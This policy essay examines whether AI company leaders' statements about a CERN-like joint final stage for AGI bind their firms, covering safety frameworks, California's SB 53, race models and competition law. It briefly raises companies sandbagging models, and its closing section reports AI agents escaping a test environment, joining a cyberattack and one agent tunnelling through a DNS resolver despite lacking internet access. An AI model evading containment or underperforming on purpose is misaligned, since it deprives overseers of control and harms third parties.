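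Scientists from outside could still help at that point. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development once AI writes code faster than people can check it. Several thousand outside experts could check more of that code, and they would have no stake in a company's next release. But they would need time to learn how the systems work, which is another reason to bring them in before the last stage.

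### One project or several supervised developers

The alternative to a joint final stage is for separate companies to build AGI under outside supervision, with safety tests or agreed limits on their speed. The main advantage of a joint project is that its members would no longer race each other. Supervised companies would still want to be first and would have a reason to make their models look weaker than they were, as Kaplan fears they might with loss. A supervisor would have to detect this, while scientists in a joint laboratory could examine the shared model directly.

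Developers outside a joint project would still be a concern. Willison (2026) quotes Pachocki's view that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI. If a joint project spent ten years on rigorous science while an outsider kept building, its own models might be too weak to defend against the outsider's. Pachocki adds that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness. The objection is strongest against a project that includes only some of the leading countries, and much weaker if inspectors can find large training runs elsewhere.

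A single project could be more secure than several companies because thieves would have fewer targets. If each of six companies independently had a 10 per cent chance of having its best model stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 47 per cent. A single project with twice the risk of any one company would have a 20 per cent chance. These probabilities are only illustrative, and they leave out some drawbacks of a joint project. Thieves would get every company's best methods at once, and people from many countries would have access. Secrecy as strict as MAGIC's would reduce that risk but make it harder for outsiders to check what the laboratory was doing.

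The most serious objection to a single project is that whoever controlled it might have more power than any government or company has ever had. Forethought's kill switches and divided weights are meant to prevent this. Supporters of a joint project can reply that a race may produce a monopoly anyway, if one company's AI improves itself too fast for anyone to catch up. Having several supervised developers protects people from concentrated power only as long as none of them gets too far ahead. Separate companies therefore look safer on this point if supervisors can keep them roughly level, but otherwise an institution with many members and real vetoes would be better than a private winner.

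A single laboratory would also expose every country that used its model to the same mistakes. If a flawed practice environment taught the model to deceive people, for example, there would be no independently built AI to fall back on. Having separate developers reduces this risk, but less than it might seem, because they all rely on similar neural networks and training methods.

Having several developers is worse when a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of six developers had an independent 5 per cent chance of irreversibly losing control of its AI, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 26 per cent. One project with the same 5 per cent risk would be much safer, and would have more time to reduce it. Someone who expects people to be able to recover from the first serious failure therefore has good reason to prefer several developers, but someone who does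 not should prefer one, provided it is really more careful.

Different companies also try different safety methods and criticise each other's. Pachocki proposed perplexity as a measure, and within two weeks a competitor had used OpenAI's own models to show what it missed. A single laboratory might have adopted the measure without anyone pointing out its gaps so forcefully. The network of laboratories that Hausenloy and colleagues mention would keep some of this variety, and a joint project could also pay separate teams to try different approaches and look for faults in each other's work.

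Kaplan, however, could make his criticism only because OpenAI had published its figures. METR's readers still cannot see most of the evidence that Anthropic removed. Companies learn from each other's safety methods only when they share enough to test them. They could start sharing that much now, without merging or agreeing on how close AGI is.

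## Do the statements bind the companies?

No AI company has bound itself to a CERN-like collaboration in the last stage of building AGI. Company leaders have raised the idea in interviews, a blog post and a staff meeting, but none of these statements obliges a company to act. OpenAI once promised in writing to stop competing with any safety-minded rival that came close to building AGI, but it left that promise out of the principles it published in April 2026.

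A commitment is binding if someone other than the company can enforce it, or if the company cannot drop it at will. Four tests help to show whether a particular statement qualifies:

- Can the speaker commit the company?
- Is the promised act definite enough for people to tell whether the company has done it?
- If the promise depends on a condition, can that condition come about, and can outsiders check that it has?
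- Can anyone enforce the promise?

Hassabis's answer in Davos in January 2026 does badly on all four. By saying "I think so," he agreed, at most, to recommend a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing. He could have kept that promise without stopping any training runs. Outsiders could hardly check whether the condition was met, because any company can say it is willing while the others hesitate. No one could have enforced the answer either. A spoken promise can become a contract, but usually only if the other side gives something in return or reasonably relies on it, and an interviewer does neither.

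His remarks about CERN are even further from a commitment. In Davos he described a dream, and in the spring he told Cleo Abram what "would have been great", which expresses regret about the past and commits him to nothing. OpenAI's 2023 post carried more authority because Altman, its chief executive, signed it, but he and his co-authors wrote only that governments "could" set up a joint project. In October 2026 Altman reportedly gave OpenAI a one-year deadline, but only for deciding which plan to promote, which is far easier than carrying out a merger.

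### Who can commit Google?

Hassabis ran Google DeepMind when he spoke in Davos, so he could set research priorities and decide how carefully his staff tested a model. But the laboratory is a division of Alphabet, a listed company, and he could not have merged it with OpenAI or given its model weights to an international institution without the agreement of Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its board. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the shareholder votes.

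Hassabis had already tried to loosen Google's control over AGI research, and failed. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure. One idea was a structure like a non-profit's, because the founders thought that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google called off the talks in 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that May that Hassabis had told staff the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

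He was in no position to promise that Google would take part in a CERN-like final stage, because he had been unable to obtain a smaller concession from it, DeepMind's legal independence. An independent DeepMind would still have been one laboratory with the same staff, and Google could have negotiated rights to use its work. In a CERN-like final stage, Google would have to share its best methods with an institution that competitors and foreign governments helped to run.

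Google has since integrated DeepMind more closely into the company. In 2023 it combined the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Hassabis, in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff that a vice-president of product would join his leadership team and that a new board with members from across the merged groups would oversee the research. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the reorganisation of August 2026 a further erosion of DeepMind's autonomy and says that some teams were moving into the main company.

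Google made these changes to go faster. In April, Brin had urged the laboratory to speed up in a talk to hundreds of employees, according to one of Reuters' sources. By August, Google had delayed its new flagship model by two months because it still lagged behind competitors in areas such as coding. Google was concentrating its AI leadership at its Mountain View headquarters, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), but Hassabis stayed in London.

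Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini's development, frontier model research and the Gemini app. According to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026), he reports to Pichai and does not have the title of chief executive, so Google DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. Hassabis advises him. Kavukcuoglu took over the job Hassabis held when he made his best-known statements, but nothing obliges him to act on them.

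Hassabis may still have gained some influence over Alphabet's policy. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis. Pichai calls shaping the future of AGI "vitally important to Alphabet and humanity" and says that Hassabis can now give it his full attention. Hassabis writes that he will work closely with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters". If Alphabet ever negotiated over a joint project, he would be an obvious person to send. He can now argue more freely for a shared final stage, but he has less power to bring one about because he no longer decides what the laboratory trains or when.

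Some of the people who might have examined such a proposal from inside the laboratory have also moved. Google planned to transfer an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to its global affairs organisation in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The transfer put them closer to the company's lobbyists, and some staff worried that the team would become less independent and worse at spotting risks in new models.

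### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI wrote its Charter in 2018, when it was a non-profit research laboratory. In it, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions, a concern Hassabis shares. OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

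The clause passes the first test because it is OpenAI's own founding policy. It is also more definite than anything Hassabis has said about Google. If OpenAI stopped competing, it would presumably stop training its own frontier models, and its customers would notice. "Assisting" is vaguer, since it could mean handing over staff, data centres and model weights, or only some safety research.

The trigger is hard to apply. Suppose the other project were Google DeepMind's. In January 2026 Hassabis put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50 per cent, so the chance of success within two years was presumably lower. By October he thought AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2029, which might put the chance of success by the end of 2028 slightly above or below 50 per cent. The answer also depends on how AGI is defined. The Charter's definition, highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically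 valuable work, may be easier to meet than Hassabis's. OpenAI alone would judge all this, along with whether Google was safety-conscious enough, because the Charter gives no one else a role in the decision.

Altman could also argue that the clause can never apply. He has suggested that the world has more or less passed AGI already, and if it has, no other project can come close to building it before OpenAI does.

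If OpenAI had acted on the clause, the result would have been quite different from CERN. The leading company would have kept its laboratory and models, and the company behind would have stopped competing and helped it. This would have avoided the problem that the leader has the most to lose by joining an international project. But it would have left whichever company was ahead in control of AGI, with no new institution to supervise it.

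OpenAI used to present the clause as an important safeguard. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) cites the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured, removing the cap and turning its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the corporation. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured.

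Under OpenAI's new structure, no one is clearly able to enforce the clause. Delaware law lets only shareholders with a large enough stake, at least 2 per cent if the company is unlisted, sue a public benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its public purpose. A rival laboratory that wanted OpenAI's help could not sue on that ground. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the foundation and could object if it abandoned its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but OpenAI could argue that it serves that mission best by continuing to compete.

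*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, sets out five principles that guide OpenAI's work. It does not mention the Charter or the promise to assist another project. Euronews (2026) took this omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. However, Altman did not repeal the promise, and the Charter stayed on OpenAI's website. He committed to being transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, but did not explain why he left out the most demanding one.

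A blog post by Altman from the same month, quoted by Euronews, suggests a reason. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and argued for sharing the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring. On this view, helping a single project finish first would come close to giving it that power, so OpenAI can object to the old clause for much the same reason that Altman opposes a single superintelligence.

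Instead of the clause, the principles contain Altman's forecast that there will be "periods" when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before proceeding further. This sounds more like Hassabis's idea than the Charter did, since it involves governments and several laboratories and implies a pause. But expecting to need collaboration is weaker than promising it, and OpenAI alone would decide when such a period began and ended.

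*Built for broad benefit*, a June plan by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), then put more emphasis on an outside body. It calls for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, but does not offer to assist a competitor. One of its three main goals is for OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher, and Altman and Pachocki think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. OpenAI therefore planned to go through much of what might be the final stage alone, within the two-year period mentioned in the Charter.

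### Google's framework at the point where AI can do the research

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company tests its most capable models and decides whether they are safe enough to release. It would be the natural place for Google to make Hassabis's idea company policy, but none of its procedures provides for joint development with other laboratories.

The framework centers on "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google took precautions. The one closest to the final stage is "ML R&D automation level 1". A model reaches it when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers working to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. Google warns that anyone with such a model and enough computing power might soon reach far more dangerous capabilities, and that this could be catastrophic.

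For that level, Google recommends very strong protection against model theft. It would also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways. It can continue development before the safety case is complete. Hassabis would have the world's best scientists take over at this point, but under his company's written policy, Google's own staff would continue the work with better security and an internal review.

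The framework also makes several precautions depend on what other developers do. Google writes that some of them would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It recommends the strongest security for automated research, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it. Google may also consider its own security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to models of similar ability.

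Competitors' carelessness can directly lower the standard for preventing misuse, such as help with cyberattacks. If another company has already released an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. That may well be true of a single release, but if every company justifies its releases by pointing to the least careful one, the standard falls for all of them.

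Google can also revise the rules whenever it likes. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, counts the April version as the fourth in 23 months. It was still the latest as of September 2026. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share information with governments and may consider telling other organisations. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new version's stricter security but criticises its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

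### When Anthropic would pause

Anthropic once went further than either competitor, with a promise that did not depend on what other companies did. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of ability and the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without such safeguards.

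On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

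It has kept some conditional commitments, which apply to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automated research has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The commitments depend on where competitors stand:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
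| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | No commitment to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

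The last row describes the race that a CERN-like final stage is supposed to end, and it is the only case where Anthropic has made no firm promise. The policy works when Anthropic is far ahead or when every company is careful, but it gives much less protection when several companies are similarly advanced and one is careless about safety.

The promise is fairly definite in the situations it covers. Anthropic would delay development as well as release, which is more than Google offers. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, and would have to use its best judgement. Rival companies keep their unreleased models secret, so "clear evidence" that none of them is close may be nearly impossible to get.

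It is hard to determine whether even Anthropic has reached the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". The policy defines this as two years' worth of normal progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the change. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress in October 2026 seems very similar. But progress must also be twice as fast as in Anthropic's best earlier run of at least three model generations, and the trend must point to further acceleration. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July, and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

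Staff, the board and an outside reviewer can hold Anthropic to the policy to some extent. Staff can report violations anonymously, the board receives quarterly updates, and the reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. But the board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. An Anthropic insider, giving personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. By that account, the original commitment to pause was less firm than it seemed.

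Anthropic does not claim its own promises are enough. It writes in the policy that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments were adequate.

### What state law can enforce

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It covers large frontier developers, which have annual revenue of more than $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. They must also follow the framework they publish, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they do not.

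New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California normally allows 15 days. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither law requires a company to pause, share a model or join a common project. But under SB 53, a company can make a voluntary promise enforceable. Google could write into its California framework that once a model reached the automation threshold, it would stop training stronger ones until outside scientists had examined that model. If Google broke that commitment, the attorney general could sue.

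Google could end the obligation whenever it wanted, because a developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The penalty is also small for companies of this size. The Straits Times reports that Google planned to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026 to support its AI ambitions, or about $390,000 a minute, so the largest fine for a single violation would equal less than three minutes of that spending. Bad publicity from a court case would probably do more harm than the fine.

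Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its conditional promises to delay. Those promises are therefore enforceable under that part of the law only if Anthropic repeats them in the compliance framework.

The law's definition of a frontier model could also become a problem. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below California's threshold. A company that has trained one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer, but some of the law's duties apply only to models above it.

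An interview remark is not part of a company's framework, so California could not fine Google if the collaboration Hassabis hopes for never happened. The remark could conceivably fall under another part of SB 53, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The attorney general might have a case if an executive announced on television that the company had stopped training until outside scientists had checked its latest model, when it had not. But "I would like a CERN for AI" is a statement about what the speaker wants, so it would be false only if he did not want it.

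| Statement | Can the speaker commit the company? | Definite act? | Condition outsiders can check? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis in Davos, January 2026 | No | No, only advocating a pause | No | Nobody |
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Yes | Partly: stop competing, "assist" | Hardly; OpenAI judges | No clear enforcer |
| OpenAI's principles, April 2026 | Yes | No | No; OpenAI judges | Nobody |
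| Google's framework, April 2026 | Yes | Yes for security and reviews; no joint work | Partly | Google; California for the framework published under SB 53 |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, delay in two situations | Hardly; rivals' models are secret | Anthropic's board; California only if its SB 53 framework repeats the promise |

### Can a statement matter without binding anyone?

Defenders of such statements can reply that norms often come before rules, and that a company damages its reputation when it ignores its own words. The history of the safety frameworks supports the first point. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and a company published the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with published policies. By January 2026, California required the largest developers to publish a framework.

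European rules could also give a voluntary norm some force. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which METR (2025) interprets as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. Best practice depends partly on what leading companies already do. If several of them gave outside scientists a role in the last stage of development, a signatory that refused to do the same might have to explain its refusal to regulators.

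Hassabis's remarks have already had some influence on a competitor. When Altman told OpenAI's staff in October 2026 which paths the company might promote, he included the "Demis plan". Hassabis had no authority over OpenAI and had published no detailed design, but his repeating the idea for years had helped put a version of it among OpenAI's options.

The evidence on reputation is less encouraging, because the embarrassment of breaking or abandoning a promise has not so far been enough to stop AI companies from doing it. Journalists noticed when OpenAI left out its promise to assist a rival and when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but both companies went ahead. In February 2025 Google also dropped its 2018 pledge not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

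A norm that spread by example can also weaken that way, because each company's retreat gives the others a better excuse for their own. Anthropic justified dropping its pause by what competitors might do, and Google's framework lets it take competitors' weaker safeguards into account.

Safety frameworks spread because a company could read a competitor's document, copy most of it and publish its own within months. Hassabis has given other companies no such document to copy for a CERN-like final stage. He also cannot lose credibility by breaking a promise about it, because he has never said what Google would do or when. If Alphabet promised to let outside scientists examine the first model that reached its automation threshold, it could still change its mind, but the change would be public.

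## Why does no company act first?

Hassabis and Amodei both argued in January 2026 that one company, one country or even the whole West would achieve nothing by stopping alone. Altman and Pachocki wrote more mildly in June that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". The argument is that a company that stopped alone would fall behind its competitors, and someone else would build AGI anyway, perhaps with less care.

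This argument combines the claim that a company would lose a lot by stopping with the claim that its stopping would make nobody safer. The first claim is easier to defend, and both depend on how dangerous the race is.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each race to AGI or wait until they know how to build it safely. AGI is worth 100 points to whichever company builds it first and 20 points to the other, which can still use it. If both wait, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of being first, so each expects 60 points. If either company races, there is a probability p of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

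Let p be 10 per cent. This is not an outlandish figure: Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent, according to Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. The expected points, with A's first, are:

| p = 10% | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| A races | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

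If B waits, A gets 90 by racing and 60 by waiting. If B races, A gets 54 by racing and 18 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up with 54 when they could have had 60 by waiting. A promise to wait gives little assurance, since either company would gain by breaking it, so they would need an enforceable agreement.

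Now let p be 50 per cent:

| p = 50% | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| A races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

Racing against a company that waits now earns only 50 points, so if both are waiting, neither has a reason to start racing. But if A expects B to race, A should still race, because racing would earn it 30 points and waiting only 10. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The game changes to this form at a risk of 40 per cent, where a lone racer's expected score, 100 × (1 − p), falls to 60.

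Above that level, A should wait if it thinks the probability that B will wait is more than 2(1 − p)/3p. A has to be more than two-thirds sure that B will wait if the risk is 50 per cent, but only more than one-sixth sure if the risk is 80 per cent. The companies also have to agree about the danger. If A believes the risk is 50 per cent but knows that B believes it is 10 per cent, A can predict that B will race, so A will race too.

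The example assumes that the danger is the same whether one company is racing or two. If A's withdrawal made B more careful, A might gain by withdrawing, which was the hope behind the clause in OpenAI's Charter about assisting a rival. But A expects 60 points from a race that ends well and only 20 from B's success, so it would gain only if its withdrawal more than tripled the chance of avoiding disaster. That is impossible if the chance is already above one-third.

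In these numbers, company A also cares a great deal about who wins. If A valued B's success as highly as its own, waiting could never leave it worse off. So company leaders who call a unilateral pause useless are partly expressing distrust of whoever would finish in their place. Amodei has openly expressed this distrust of authoritarian governments.

### More teams, and more knowledge

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between any number of teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Enmity (e) measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed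 itself, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity in the two-company example is 0.8.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1, where μ reflects how much teams can differ in skill and e is the enmity between them. When enmity is high and teams differ little in skill, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level each one chooses.

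If every team knows every capability, the second-best team can work out how far it would have to cut safety to overtake the leader. The leader then cuts its own safety until overtaking is no longer worthwhile. With μ and e both set to 1, the average risk of disaster is:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
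| 5 | 80% | 83% |

In this model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, so does giving the teams more information about each other. Kaplan has answered OpenAI's pretraining figures "in kind", so OpenAI and Anthropic each now know better how close the other is. In the model, that is a reason to take less care.

However, unlike the teams in the model, real companies can make agreements, and they would need this kind of information to check whether a rival was keeping to a common limit. Publishing it is more dangerous if no agreement follows.

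The model also supports a joint project, since a single team with no competitors would choose full safety. But if only five of six developers merged, the merged team would still be racing the sixth.

### "You could just slow down"

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei discussed slowing AI development at a Davos panel chaired by Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei thought AI might be better than people at everything in one to two years, or a little longer, while Hassabis forecast five to ten years. When Hassabis raised the idea of a slower, coordinated pace, Amodei replied, "I prefer your timelines."

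A few minutes later, Amodei said he wished they had five to ten years, and asked why, if his own forecast was right, they couldn't slow down to match Hassabis's forecast. "Well, you could just slow down," Beddoes said. Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was very hard to make an enforceable agreement for both sides to slow down. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the only competition left would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident the two of them could work that out.

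Neither Amodei nor Hassabis offered to slow down or asked the other to. Amodei also left out OpenAI, Meta and xAI, which were not on the stage and would also have had to agree. Hassabis said he was sure the best minds could solve the technical problem of making AI safe if they had enough time and worked together, but he thought it would be much harder if separate projects were racing each other.

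Amodei has since given figures that suggest the claim about the West is too strong. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the American companies slowed down together, they could therefore gain some valuable months before Chinese developers caught up, though less time than Amodei would like. He thinks "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

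Amodei thinks pausing made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about the risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By his own account, that objection no longer holds, because current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong.

### Competition law

A company can slow down by itself without breaking competition law, but agreeing with a competitor to slow down may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat a deal between rivals to limit output as illegal without weighing its benefits. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hold back their next models for six months, a customer could argue that they had made such a deal.

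American authorities have objected before to companies agreeing to delay a technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the country's carmakers of conspiring to hold back devices that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. Safety is not necessarily a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that price competition between engineers would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that nobody could justify a restraint on competition by arguing that competition was harmful.

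Even a public offer carries some legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, of using remarks on an earnings call to invite its only rival to end a price war. A similar case against an executive who says "we will slow down if they do" is unlikely because the offer concerns safety, not prices, but a company's lawyers would probably still prefer a vague remark to a precise one.

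Under a 1984 law, since extended to joint production, American courts must weigh the benefits of a joint research venture against its harm to competition, so a CERN-like project might be easier to defend than an agreement simply to slow down. But the law does not generally protect an agreement by members to give up their own research outside the venture, which is the part that would end the race. A full merger of the leading laboratories would also need to pass merger review.

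Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October, also calls for the labs to act together and for governments to change the labs' incentives and make coordination easier.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until the US government takes the lead. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies allowed to discuss how fast to release models could also use the meetings to protect their market from newcomers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, says that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, which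 is also an argument against an exemption.

A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the competition law problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals. Competition law can explain why the companies have not signed an agreement, but not why none of them has paused for long on its own.

### Washington and Beijing

The American government has been hostile to international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. That seems to rule out both a CERN for AGI with real authority and the inspection agency that Altman prefers.

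By the autumn of 2026 the White House had accepted some narrower measures. Siegler (2026) writes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that in August it was planning to vet frontier models before companies released them widely. During a Chinese state visit in September, it took steps to set up a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes the hotline and says that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence has called for outside evaluators inside AI companies. As he describes them, these measures would help governments notice danger and warn each other about it, but would not limit how capable a model may become.

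China is publicly more supportive of international institutions. It signed the 2025 Paris summit declaration, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. That July, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China published the same day, supports shared safety standards and a central role for the United Nations.

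The Chinese proposals do not offer to stop short of AGI, however. They put heavy emphasis on access: helping poorer countries to build AI, sharing open models, and removing barriers to technology. Export controls on chips are one such barrier, and they are the measure Amodei relies on most. If an American company wanted China to join the final stage, Beijing would therefore ask for the chips at the start, while Washington would want proof of good behaviour before allowing their sale.

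The hotline could still help. In an assurance game, the two sides need reasons to believe each other, and governments that promptly report accidents to each other will learn something about each other's honesty. But reporting an accident is much easier than proving that no secret training run exists.

### OpenAI stops in September 2026

Two of the leading companies have recently slowed down without waiting for the others. OpenAI went first, after an accident in July 2026. Thousands of its AI agents broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused training for two weeks to improve its security. It also had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical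 capabilities*.

The new controls, which OpenAI announced on 18 August, lasted about a month. On 20 September, during an information-search test, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found that it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and said it was again pausing the training of its most advanced models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

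Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for recursive self-improvement, said that all inference for its most capable models would remain stopped along with training, so nobody could run them even for tests. OpenAI did not set a date for restarting. It said it would first have to confirm that it had closed the gap, and then have testers attack the system again. On 30 November Altman and Brockman wrote about the pause in the past tense, which suggests that it lasted nine weeks at most.

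They said it had come "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin, and used it to argue for shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. They did not say how large the cost was. Altman had made a similar appeal to the UN Security Council in the week of the disclosure, asking countries to adopt common standards for frontier AI.

No competitor appears to have stopped in response. After the first pause, Siegler thought all the frontier companies had gone quiet, and compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. But he noted that there was no formal agreement, and the companies had no race official to order a slowdown. The closest thing to a response came in November, when Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until January. Amodei said the delay was to improve the company's security and alignment and that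 no incident had prompted it, so he did not present it as a response to OpenAI.

The September pause is good evidence against the claim that a company cannot stop alone without falling behind. OpenAI paused twice in three months and was still among the leaders at the end of the year. The pause is also evidence that stopping can do some good whatever other companies do, because OpenAI's own agents were breaking out and could not do so while switched off.

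Suppose again that six developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of their AI. If one withdraws, the chance of at least one disaster falls only from 26 to 23 per cent. But if that company's risk is 20 per cent instead of 5, its withdrawal cuts the overall chance from 38 to 23 per cent. The company with the worst controls can reduce the overall risk most by stopping, and it does not need anyone's agreement to do so.

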